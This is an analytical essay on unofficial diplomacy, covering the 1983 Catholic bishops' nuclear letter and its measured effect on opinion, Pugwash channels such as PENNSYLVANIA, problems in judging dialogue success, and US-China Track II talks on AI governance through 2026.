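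When all the bishops met in Chicago in May, they changed "curb" back to "halt" and adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*. They opposed starting a nuclear war, opposed attacks on civilians and doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. Like John Paul II the year before, they accepted deterrence only as a temporary step towards disarmament. The administration had persuaded the bishops to describe its policy more sympathetically, but not to change their position on first use.

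### Beside the freeze campaign

The bishops joined a debate that a much larger movement had started. Freeze campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, and then to negotiate reductions. In November 1982 voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze on the ballot approved it. Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* notes that the bishops' second draft came out just before the election, and says the states "followed their advice". The draft may have won some late votes, but campaigners had put the question on the ballots months earlier, while the bishops were still writing.

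The votes were also non-binding. New Jersey's referendum, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, only required a state official to send the result to Washington. It also proposed using the money saved for "human needs and tax reduction", so some people may have voted for the savings.

Support for a freeze went well beyond Catholics. A Gallup poll reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* found that most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policies, yet would back a freeze under the right conditions. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops voted in Chicago, but it had been debating the resolution since March, so the bishops' vote can hardly have been the cause. The White House treated the freeze as a serious political threat, and tried both to defeat the movement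 and to take over its appeal, so it is hard to say how much of any later change in Reagan's language was a response to the bishops in particular.

### What Catholics told the pollsters

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, made the best-known claim for the letter's effect on opinion in a 1985 article, "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb". He used the General Social Survey, which a research centre at the University of Chicago conducts with a new national sample in most years. Interviewers ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of problems, including "the military, armaments and defense". According to Wald's *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992), Greeley reported a 20 per cent rise in Catholic opposition to weapons spending between 1983 and 1984.

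Kenneth Wald, a political scientist, reanalysed the same survey and concluded that the letter had caused a "sharp but short-lived reaction" against military spending among Catholics. He found that it had the most effect on those with strong ties to the church, even though devout Catholics had usually been more nationalistic. (Catholics were the country's largest denomination but supplied only one per cent of its conscientious objectors in the two world wars.) This pattern suggests that the bishops' message caused the shift, since a general change of mood would have had no obvious reason to affect churchgoers most. Wald also checked whether Catholics had simply become more liberal about public spending, and found their views on other items essentially stable.

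*Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998* (Smith, 1999) gives figures for the whole public, which help readers judge the relative size of the Catholic shift. Interviewers conducted the survey mainly between February and April.

| Year | Too little on the military | Too much | Stage of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 60.9% | 12.0% | Not yet begun |
| 1982 | 31.2% | 31.6% | Before the first draft |
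| 1983 | 25.5% | 34.3% | After the second draft, before the final text |
| 1984 | 17.8% | 39.1% | One year after |
| 1985 | 15.5% | 42.0% | Two years after |

Most of the shift in public opinion against military spending therefore came before the bishops had shared a draft. The obvious reason is that Reagan was already spending much more, so fewer people thought the country was spending too little.

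Greeley's 20 per cent could mean a rise of 20 percentage points or a rise of one fifth. Catholics were about a quarter of American adults, so if their share saying "too much" rose by 20 points and nobody else moved, the national figure would rise by about 5 points, close to the actual 4.8. If Catholics started near the national average and their share rose by only a fifth, from about 34 to 41 per cent, other Americans must have moved by about 4 points, and Catholics moved only about 3 points more than they did. Wald's word "sharp" suggests the larger reading, and the arithmetic is consistent with it.

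The larger reading also has problems. In 1984 the survey's designers tested three wordings, each on about a third of the sample: the original item, "national defense" and "strengthening national defense". *A Preliminary Analysis of Methodological Experiments on the 1984 GSS* (Smith 1984) reports that each version had only 350 to 450 respondents. That leaves around 100 Catholics per version, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. Greeley used only the people who heard the original wording.

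Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant gap between Catholics and Protestants only on the original wording, and concluded that the two groups did not differ much about defence. Wald replied that the original question was better because it was more specific. He combined the answers to it with those to the "national defense" wording, which showed the same pattern, and got percentages close to Greeley's. The word "armaments" may have reminded Catholics of the bishops' subject, in which case the letter turned them against weapons more than against defence in general. But the survey gave each wording to a small, randomly chosen group, so the gap on one of them could also be partly due to chance.

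In 1987 fewer than a third of Catholics said they had heard of the letter. If a third knew of it in 1984 and only they could respond, about 60 per cent of them would have had to change their answer to produce a 20-point shift, which would be a very large effect for one document. However, awareness was probably higher in 1984, and Wald points out that people can pick up an idea without knowing where it came from. Catholics did not often hear about the letter in church. In one survey of the diocese of Richmond, only 10 per cent of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In 1989, 28 per cent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, compared with more than 70 per cent for abortion.

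The survey interviewed different people each year, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. Comparing Catholics with Protestants removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally, but not of other events that influenced Catholics more. The survey question did not mention nuclear weapons. The 1983 interviews followed months of publicity about the second draft, so some Catholics may already have responded to it. If so, comparing 1983 with 1984 would understate the effect.

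By 1985 the gap between Catholics and Protestants had returned to about its size before the letter. Catholics in Gallup polls were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defence. The national figure kept rising that year, so other Americans may have caught up while some Catholics returned to their earlier view.

Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book about the letter, saw a larger effect on support for the freeze. In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), he compares Gallup polls from 1982 to 1984, in which 70 to 84 per cent of Catholics supported a freeze, with a 1983 University of Notre Dame study that found 92 per cent. He thinks the letter clearly explains the difference. But these were different surveys, possibly of different kinds of Catholics, and the article also argues that Catholics accepted the letter because it matched what they already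 thought.

The bishops probably did change the opinions of some churchgoing Catholics for a year or so, which is more than most public statements achieve. It is much harder to link that change to a government decision. Wald repeats in a footnote a suggestion that the letter's timing helped secure Senate ratification of SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, but the Senate never ratified it. Military budgets did stop growing in real terms after 1985, but by then far more Americans of all kinds thought the country was spending too much on the military than too little, and Congress was worried about the deficit.

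### An argument for missile defence

The letter may have helped the missile defence programme, which the bishops did not want. They argued that the country could not go on indefinitely protecting itself by threatening mass killing. Anyone who accepts this needs another form of protection. The bishops proposed negotiated disarmament, but a supporter of missile defence could use the same premise to argue that the country should build interceptors.

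Admiral James Watkins, the chief of naval operations and a devout Catholic, shared the bishops' unease. In 1983 he said openly that mutually assured destruction was not a morally sound long-term strategy, as Bateman notes. He was also one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who discussed missile defence with Reagan in February 1983, the month before the president announced SDI. Watkins is thus the most plausible route by which Catholic doubts about deterrence could have influenced the decision to pursue SDI.

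The bishops' final letter came out six weeks after Reagan's SDI speech, so only the drafts could have influenced the speech. Even the drafts were probably not necessary, because Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons. Bateman connects the moral doubts more narrowly with Reagan's decision to seek the pope's support for SDI, and the case for that connection is stronger. The bishops' position deeply disturbed the administration, and SDI allowed it to agree with them that deterrence was morally unsatisfactory while continuing to build weapons. The bishops' criticism probably did more to shape how Reagan's officials defended SDI than to bring the programme about.

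The bishops did not accept the administration's use of their premise. In 1988, five years after SDI began, Bernardin discussed the morality of deterrence and SDI in *Arms Control Today*. *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation that year, accused the bishops of "moral disarmament".

### Churches in Europe

European bishops struggled with whether a country may threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out. *After Tension, Detente* (1984), a survey of their statements, finds that no Catholic bishop or bishops' conference in Europe had approved any use of nuclear weapons or demanded that their country scrap its weapons at once. In May 1983 the Dutch bishops condemned all use and did not approve of threats either, though they allowed governments to keep the weapons while negotiating reductions. That November the French bishops condemned attacks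 on cities but defended the threat, writing that "threat is not use".

*After Tension, Detente* raises a good objection to the French bishops' position. If the threat is sincere, the president intends to commit what the bishops call a crime. If it is a bluff and French officials know this, the enemy will probably know too and will not be deterred. If only the president and prime minister know, the church is telling everyone below them that they may prepare for a massacre in good conscience. The article concludes that the French formula "preserves either deterrence or morality, but not both". A defender of the bishops could answer that even a small chance that France would fire might deter an enemy, and that merely possessing the missiles creates that chance. The bishops of England and Wales considered a policy of this kind, in which a country possesses the weapons without stating any intention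 to use them. In December 1982 they sent a delegation to ask the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, whether any effective threat could satisfy their moral principles, but the government never published an answer.

A Church of England working party made a more radical proposal in October 1982. Its report, *The Church and the Bomb*, recommended that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The General Synod, the church's governing assembly, rejected this in February 1983 and voted instead to oppose the first use of nuclear weapons. Margaret Thatcher's government kept Britain's weapons and continued to buy Trident missiles from the United States, and NATO kept its first-use policy.

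The churches had more effect in the Netherlands. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in western Europe, including 48 cruise missiles on Dutch soil. The Interchurch Peace Council (IKV), which the main Dutch churches had founded in 1966, campaigned for the country to get rid of nuclear weapons without waiting for others. It helped organise demonstrations of several hundred thousand people in Amsterdam in 1981 and The Hague in 1983. The government repeatedly postponed its decision before agreeing in November 1985 to accept the missiles. The INF Treaty abolished them two years later, before any had arrived.

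The order of events suggests that the campaign contributed to the delay, and it could have done so through the Christian Democrats, who led the government. Many of their voters belonged to the churches behind the IKV, and enough of their members of parliament had doubts to endanger a vote. There were also huge demonstrations in West Germany and Britain, but the governments there had firmer majorities and accepted the missiles on time. The IKV needed a divided governing party as well as public support, and even then it did not persuade the government to refuse the missiles.

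### The Holy See and the 2017 treaty

Pope Francis went further than John Paul II or the American bishops had. He said that possessing nuclear weapons, as well as threatening to use them, "is to be firmly condemned". The Holy See is normally a non-voting observer at the United Nations, but it took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a full member. It voted for the treaty in July 2017, as Bateman reports, and in September was among the first to ratify it. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

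The Holy See's vote for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was not needed, since 122 states voted in favour. It may have had more influence before the vote. At a conference in Vienna in December 2014, it circulated a paper questioning whether deterrence was still morally acceptable, which gave campaigners an argument from an institution that had once tolerated deterrence. But Austria, Ireland, Mexico and the other governments that led the effort had opposed nuclear weapons for decades and did not need the Holy See to persuade them.

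Supporters say the treaty works by building a norm, a shared expectation that makes some conduct harder to defend. They compare it with the ban on landmines, after which some countries that never joined stopped making or exporting them. They expect the treaty to gradually make it harder for governments to finance nuclear weapons or station them in allied countries. The behaviour of the treaty's opponents gives this view some support. The United States, Britain and France announced in 2017 that they would never join, and in 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. Governments do not usually lobby against a treaty they expect to have no effect, though the United States may only have wanted to keep its allies together.

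The case against is that the treaty binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Countries that felt threatened still sought nuclear protection, as Finland and Sweden did by joining NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bateman thinks that condemning possession will probably alienate the nuclear powers and reduce the Vatican's influence, whereas John Paul's conditional acceptance of deterrence gave it a greater voice. But no disarmament can be traced to that greater voice, so Francis may have had less to lose than Bateman suggests. Bateman also quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms control official under President Obama, who spoke in 2015 of the Vatican's "huge moral impact" on disarmament. She was being diplomatic, and she added that getting rid of the weapons would take many practical steps.

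The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. Its parliament had insisted that it attend after a petition from a group that included PAX, formed when the IKV merged with a Catholic peace movement. The Dutch government then cast the only vote against the treaty, because joining would have conflicted with its NATO commitments. No NATO country has cited the treaty and sent home the American bombs on its territory, which would be the best evidence for the new norm.

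## Comparing cases: failures, harms and studies of many dialogues

Most of the unofficial channels that historians write about are famous because an agreement followed. Historians rarely write books about conferences that changed nothing, and the participants seldom publicize them. Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome. A researcher who picks cases by how they ended cannot tell what made them end that way.

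To find out whether trust helps dialogues succeed, a historian has to study the failures as well as the successes. Suppose rival states have held 100 dialogues, agreements followed ten of them, and officials trusted the participants in nine of those ten. If officials also trusted the participants in 81 of the other 90, then agreements followed 9 of the 90 trusted dialogues and 1 of the 10 others. That is 10 per cent either way, so trust made no difference. If officials trusted the participants in only nine of the failures, then agreements followed half of the trusted dialogues (9 of 18) and about 1 per cent of the rest (1 of 82). The historian can't tell which case is true from the ten successes, because they are the same in both.

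Even the best scholarship leans towards successes. In his 2023 presentation, Evangelista listed two dozen arms control agreements and five areas where transnational movements had at least partly succeeded, including nuclear testing, missile defence and on-site inspection. He named no failures on his slides, though he may have described some aloud.

A good reply to this criticism is that if a few large successes produce most of the benefit, a donor should care more about their size than about the typical result. Suppose a foundation pays $500,000 for each of 100 dialogues. If ninety-nine achieve nothing and one brings about a treaty worth $1 billion, the benefit is still twenty times the $50 million spent. Martin studied the ABM Treaty for this reason.

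The foundation still needs to know how often dialogues succeed, however. A famous case can show how a dialogue works and how much it might be worth, but not how many dialogues the foundation would have to pay for to get another success. If one dialogue in 2,000 brought about such a treaty, the foundation would just break even. If each dialogue that appeared to succeed had only a one-in-four chance of having made the difference, the foundation would need one apparent success in every 500 dialogues to break even.

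### Studies of many dialogues

Researchers disagree about what makes a dialogue successful. Some ask whether participants came to trust or understand the other side, while others look for the participants' ideas in official negotiations. Fisher and colleagues find that trust and empathy usually grow during a dialogue, but that studies conflict over whether the change lasts. Some evidence suggests that it reverses after people go home, especially if the conflict continues. Randomised experiments could settle such questions, but researchers have run few. In one, by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren, contact between members of hostile religious groups hardly reduced prejudice, but it did reduce discrimination in mixed classes. For dialogues meant to change policy, most evidence still comes from single case studies.

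Statistical work is rare. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, made the first comparison across a large number of mediation efforts. Official mediators tended to be the most effective, which he attributes to their greater leverage and resources. Official and unofficial mediators working together could do better than either alone. Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, however. For example, if they mostly entered conflicts that were already close to settlement, they would appear more effective than they were. To correct for this, Böhmelt first estimated what makes a conflict likely to attract mediation, then used that estimate to adjust the comparison of results.

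This is useful evidence against expecting much from unofficial efforts alone. But Böhmelt studied outsiders who intervened in other people's conflicts. Pugwash had no mediator with leverage over Washington and Moscow, so his results apply to it only loosely.

Comparing rival states that hold dialogues with those that don't raises a similar problem. When relations improve, governments issue visas, let their experts travel and become more willing to sign treaties. Dialogues and agreements would therefore occur together even if the dialogues had no effect. Conversely, if foundations pay for talks mainly where war seems likely, dialogues will occur alongside bad relations, and a useful programme may appear ineffective.

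The Israeli-Palestinian conflict shows how closely unofficial work can follow official politics. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) lists 79 unofficial projects between 1992 and 2004. While the governments were negotiating, 28 of the 44 projects aimed mainly at a concrete result, such as proposals for a peace agreement. After official talks collapsed and violence resumed in 2000, only 9 of 25 did, as organisers turned towards building relationships and public support. Policy dialogue was therefore more common when peace looked closer, but much of it existed because official talks were already under way.

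### How results reach governments

In To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*, Peter Jones describes the usual method for unofficial talks. He runs the Ottawa Dialogue, a Canadian university programme that organises them. Six to eight people from each side meet for three or four days at a time, often over a year or two. They usually begin by venting their anger. Meals and trips together help them see one another as decent people, and the organisers then ask them to treat the conflict as a problem they share. Participants close to their governments can carry the results home.

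Ideas from unofficial dialogues sometimes reach government when participants take official jobs, as when Wiesner and Kissinger moved to the White House. Global Brief's *the future of track two diplomacy* (2015) describes this kind of transfer, and adds that a dialogue may matter more for showing that a new approach is possible than for any particular proposal. Jones describes a more gradual route in the Israeli-Palestinian case, where years of talks among academics and people close to the leadership led to secret meetings in Norway with officials present, and then to the Oslo agreement of 1993.

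Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed people who ran such projects and found that most had only vague ideas of how their participants would influence governments. One thought only members of the elite should attend, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third recommended journalists, but nobody had tested these beliefs. Nearly half of the interviewees also worried that projects kept inviting the same people, most of whom already favoured peace.

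Fisher and colleagues report an "autonomy dilemma", identified by the political scientist Herman Kraft, in which participants close to officials learn more and have more influence but think less critically. Çuhadar found that passing a dialogue's ideas to only one side tends to fail, however well connected the participants are, and that leaders must also be open to outside ideas. Before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, an Israeli group gave ideas from its dialogue on Jerusalem to the American mediators, who tried some of them in the negotiations. Those ideas got further than most Pugwash proposals are known to have, but the summit still ended without an agreement.

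South Africa is a more encouraging case. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, examined three unofficial initiatives that brought white South Africans together with the African National Congress in the years before official negotiations began. He concludes that these meetings directly informed government decisions about negotiating and also affected public opinion and party politics. Jones adds that churches had sponsored quiet discussions there for decades. In Mozambique, Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay community, invited the government and the rebels to talks that led to official peace negotiations. Religious organisations can therefore do more than issue appeals. But in both countries the parties were fighting over how to govern a single state. They would have to live together afterwards, so they had a stronger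 reason to settle than two distant nuclear powers have.

### The PENNSYLVANIA channel

Pugwash's own attempt at peacemaking during the Vietnam War began at a meeting in Paris in June 1967, where Kissinger, then advising the State Department, discussed the war with Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist. Marcovitch's friend Raymond Aubrac had hosted the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in 1946. The two Frenchmen flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong told them that North Vietnam would negotiate once the United States stopped bombing it, and that Washington need not announce the halt. Kissinger reported this to Washington, where officials code-named the channel PENNSYLVANIA.

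The Johnson administration replied in August with an offer to stop the bombing if talks would follow promptly, and said it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. This softened its position, because it had previously wanted an explicit military concession in return. Johnson also agreed to suspend attacks around Hanoi from 24 August, when Marcovitch and Aubrac hoped to return there.

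But in the days before the suspension, American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily. North Vietnam refused the two men visas, so they gave the message to its representative in Paris. In September Hanoi rejected the offer as an ultimatum, and by late October its representative would no longer see them.

McNamara, who had promoted the channel inside the government, later said that it laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks. Part of his claim holds up. Johnson made nearly the same offer publicly at San Antonio on 29 September, so the exchange had helped officials work out terms they kept using. The talks themselves are harder to credit to PENNSYLVANIA. They opened in May 1968, after the communist Tet offensive had shaken American confidence. Hanoi had rejected the August terms, and agreed to meet only after Johnson cut back the bombing and announced that he would not stand for re-election.

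The first two links were unusually strong in this case, because the envoys reached the top of the North Vietnamese government within weeks and their report reached the president. But the envoys could not control the bombing, and Hanoi had good reason to judge American intentions by the bombing rather than by the letter. PENNSYLVANIA may even have made the Americans look less sincere than they were.

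### The warheads nobody limited

The best comparison for the ABM Treaty is a limit on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which the same negotiators failed to agree on. MIRVs, which the United States was developing in the late 1960s, allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. They threatened deterrence at least as much as interceptors did, because they gave each side a stronger reason to fire first in a crisis. One missile with ten warheads could aim two at each silo and destroy five enemy missiles carrying fifty warheads in total.

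American scientists knew this and had raised the subject of the new warheads at the Moscow meeting of December 1967. After Kissinger entered the White House, Doty and other scientists continued to advise him privately. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. That month the United States proposed a MIRV ban with on-site inspection, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The United States began to deploy missiles with MIRVs in June, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

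The scientists, the channel and the years were the same for multiple warheads as for missile defence, so the channel cannot explain why the two governments limited only missile defence. Their interests explain it better. Neither government had an interceptor system it could rely on, but the United States led in multiple warheads and its military wanted to keep that lead. Limits on multiple warheads were also harder to verify, because a satellite could photograph a missile-defence radar but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. This supports the view that the scientists helped most when leaders already had little to lose by agreeing to limits.

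### Thirty-five years of talk

Some dialogues neither visibly fail nor visibly succeed. In 1991 retired Indian and Pakistani diplomats, generals and academics began meeting at Neemrana, a fort in Rajasthan, to discuss Kashmir, nuclear weapons and trade. The Neemrana Dialogue has met on and off since. In that time both countries have tested nuclear weapons, fought a small war at Kargil in 1999 and exchanged missile strikes in May 2025. It is hard to identify any agreement that either government adopted from the dialogue.

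Its defenders can say that relations might have been worse without it, and that confidential talks leave few traces. Jones also argues that long dialogues often look fruitless until the politics change, as they did in South Africa. He is right about South Africa, but anyone could use this argument to defend any dialogue indefinitely. Many years without a visible result should make us less confident that a dialogue is useful. Suppose a useful dialogue has a 5 per cent chance of producing a visible result each year. The chance that it would produce none in 35 years is 0.95 to the power of 35, or about 17 per cent. Someone who at first thought the dialogue equally likely to be useful or useless should, after 35 years without a visible result, put the chance that it is useful at about 14 per cent. That could still justify a cheap series of meetings, but not much confidence in them.

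### Soviet delegates and Western officials

The Soviet government chose which scientists went to Pugwash and watched what they said there. According to the historian Fabian Lüscher, who has studied the Soviet group before 1960, a delegate who departed too openly from his government's position could lose his place at the next conference, but if he only repeated it he would lose the trust of his Western colleagues. They had reason to be wary, since Moscow was sponsoring other peace congresses to promote its foreign policy. By the mid-1960s the government's control had loosened, which helps explain how Soviet delegates could quarrel over missile defence at the 1967 conference.

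Control also made joint statements hard to interpret, because a Soviet scientist who signed one might have changed his mind or might have been following instructions. Pugwash also risked being used for propaganda. In September 1959, after Khrushchev called for complete disarmament at the United Nations, Cyrus Eaton telegraphed the leaders of Pugwash to suggest that they endorse the proposal at once. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, replied that the conferences could bring scientists together only if they did not take sides. His caution limited the damage, but it also kept Pugwash from saying much about the largest disputes.

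Suspicion at home continued anyway. In May 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. The study gave more attention to Eaton and Bertrand Russell than to the scientists. By then the Kennedy administration was more open to Pugwash, partly because some of its own advisers had taken part. British officials also became more receptive. At first they regarded Pugwash as little better than a communist front, then they tried to influence who went and what the British group did. Rotblat resisted. By the early 1960s the Foreign Office considered the meetings respectable and possibly useful.

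Western governments seem to have used the conferences more to learn about the Soviet government than to find ideas for policy. They briefed some participants beforehand and questioned them afterwards. The reports themselves had less influence, as Dean's doubts about the sealed stations suggest. Sometimes the two sides learned each other's views without changing their own, as at a conference in Moscow in late 1960. According to Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov warned Walt Rostow there that the Soviet Union would respond if Kennedy built many more missiles. Rostow answered that such a build-up would make deterrence more stable, but Kuznetsov dismissed the explanation.

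### What unofficial talks can make worse

The most obvious danger is that a government mistakes a private opinion for an official one, as Khrushchev did when he took the sealed stations for an agreed Western proposal. Participants can also spread a falsehood that suits one side. Kaplan and Meselson defended the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in good faith and so helped Moscow conceal a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is probably the clearest harm in Pugwash's history. They were easier to deceive because of the trust between scientists that had made persuasion possible in other cases.

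Talks about a new technology can also give away information. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry about two kinds of leak in dialogues on advanced AI. A participant might explain, perhaps by accident, how to build something dangerous, because some methods for making AI systems safer also make them more useful to a rival. A participant might also reveal how capable a country's systems already are, either to build trust or because research priorities are hard to discuss otherwise. A rival could use that knowledge to attack a weakness or decide where to invest.

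It is less clear whether such disclosures would speed up an arms race. Governments that overestimate a rival may relax when they learn the truth, but those that find themselves nearly level may cut corners to get ahead. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of the problem. In the older one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, this happens only if a small lead in performance greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models treat each developer as a single rational actor, although few large organisations behave that way.

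Guest and Williams also note that American policymakers sometimes complain about having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. A government can then treat attendance as a favour and withdraw it when relations worsen, which is when the other side most needs to know what that government is thinking.

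## Unofficial talks on AI between China and the United States

In August 2022 China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, lists these talks among many failed dialogues in a September 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. American and Chinese experts nevertheless continued an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that they had started in 2019. By late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI themselves, and some participants in the unofficial meetings think they helped bring this about.

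### Who meets, and what they publish

The 2019 dialogue brings together the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It had met nine times by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The meetings took place in neutral countries and were privately funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, told an audience at the Brookings Institution (2025) that he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years.

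The two institutions have published an interim report and, in August 2024, a shared glossary of AI terms, which Kahl called a key outcome. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that defining the terms helped participants see where the two sides perceived risks differently.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, explained why a glossary can take five years of meetings. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he recalled that Americans and Chinese had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote their definitions down. He was describing a Track II series that met in Thailand in May 2024, but DefenseScoop did not name the organiser. The participants had worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and then on standards for testing military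 AI and investigating accidents.

In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed a pilot from another country because an algorithm had failed. The participants realised that nobody would believe the algorithm had failed unless the first country had already shown how it tested its weapons. A former senior American official thought this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss general principles. The only evidence that it changed their minds is this American account. The official also recalled a Chinese participant suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough.

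The participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly scientists. The Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting in Britain in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Like Pugwash, the group talks in private and then publishes a statement. In Beijing in March 2024 it proposed "red lines" for AI developers, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The statement cited Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments as a precedent.

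There are many other series. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. A broader Track 1.5 dialogue began in 2023, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, hosted its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reported about 40 participants. The Chinese side included government personnel, while Xinhua described the Americans as strategic and business figures.

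AI was one of several topics at that meeting, along with trade, healthcare and food security. Participants called for both countries to carry out what their presidents had already agreed, so at least in this case, the dialogue was getting ideas from the governments.

### What the governments have done

The table sets the official steps beside the unofficial ones.

| Date | Governments | Unofficial channels |
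|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue begins |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi Jinping agree to hold talks on AI | |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Experts meet in Thailand |
| August 2024 | | Brookings and Tsinghua publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a new dialogue | A Tsinghua organiser proposes a way to communicate about AI incidents |
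| August 2026 | | The third Track 1.5 meeting discusses AI |
| September 2026 | Officials hold the first session; the governments agree on an incident channel | |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary | |

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 ended without a joint statement. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's "misuse" of AI and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the conversation drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technology specialists while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

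Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* views the talks more favorably, treating a calm discussion between rivals as progress in itself. It suggests that the Chinese Foreign Ministry saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship. If so, the choice of diplomats was deliberate, and better preparation might not have changed it.

No second round followed under Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected it to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that officials had held the first session during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

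At a summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House did not define "incident". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said who would staff the channel by mid-November.

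Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second, narrower version would let an AI system choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation.

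The published text may settle which version is right, but the two governments sometimes describe the same agreement differently. In September the White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange due by November as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

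### Groundwork for Geneva?

In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, Brookings published an article with the phrase "laying the groundwork" in its title. Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold the talks, so the article is a claim about the past as much as a prediction. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began four years before the presidents' agreement, so it at least passes the hoop test on dates.

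An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting made the case more fully to DefenseScoop. The participant thought that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven things Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2023 without Track II dialogues, because the subject was so complicated that someone had to make officials comfortable recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, and the participant, a former official, knew how officials prepare summits. But the participant credited Track II in general, not Brookings and Tsinghua specifically.

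The evidence for the four links is uneven. Contact is certain. Ideas also reached the American government, because the team that went to Thailand briefed Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again afterwards. But those briefings took place six months after the presidents' agreement. The evidence for the earlier years is the participant's general remark that former officials can talk to old colleagues "over a beer". The participant could say only that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". This gap is serious because Çuhadar found that passing ideas to only one government tends to fail.

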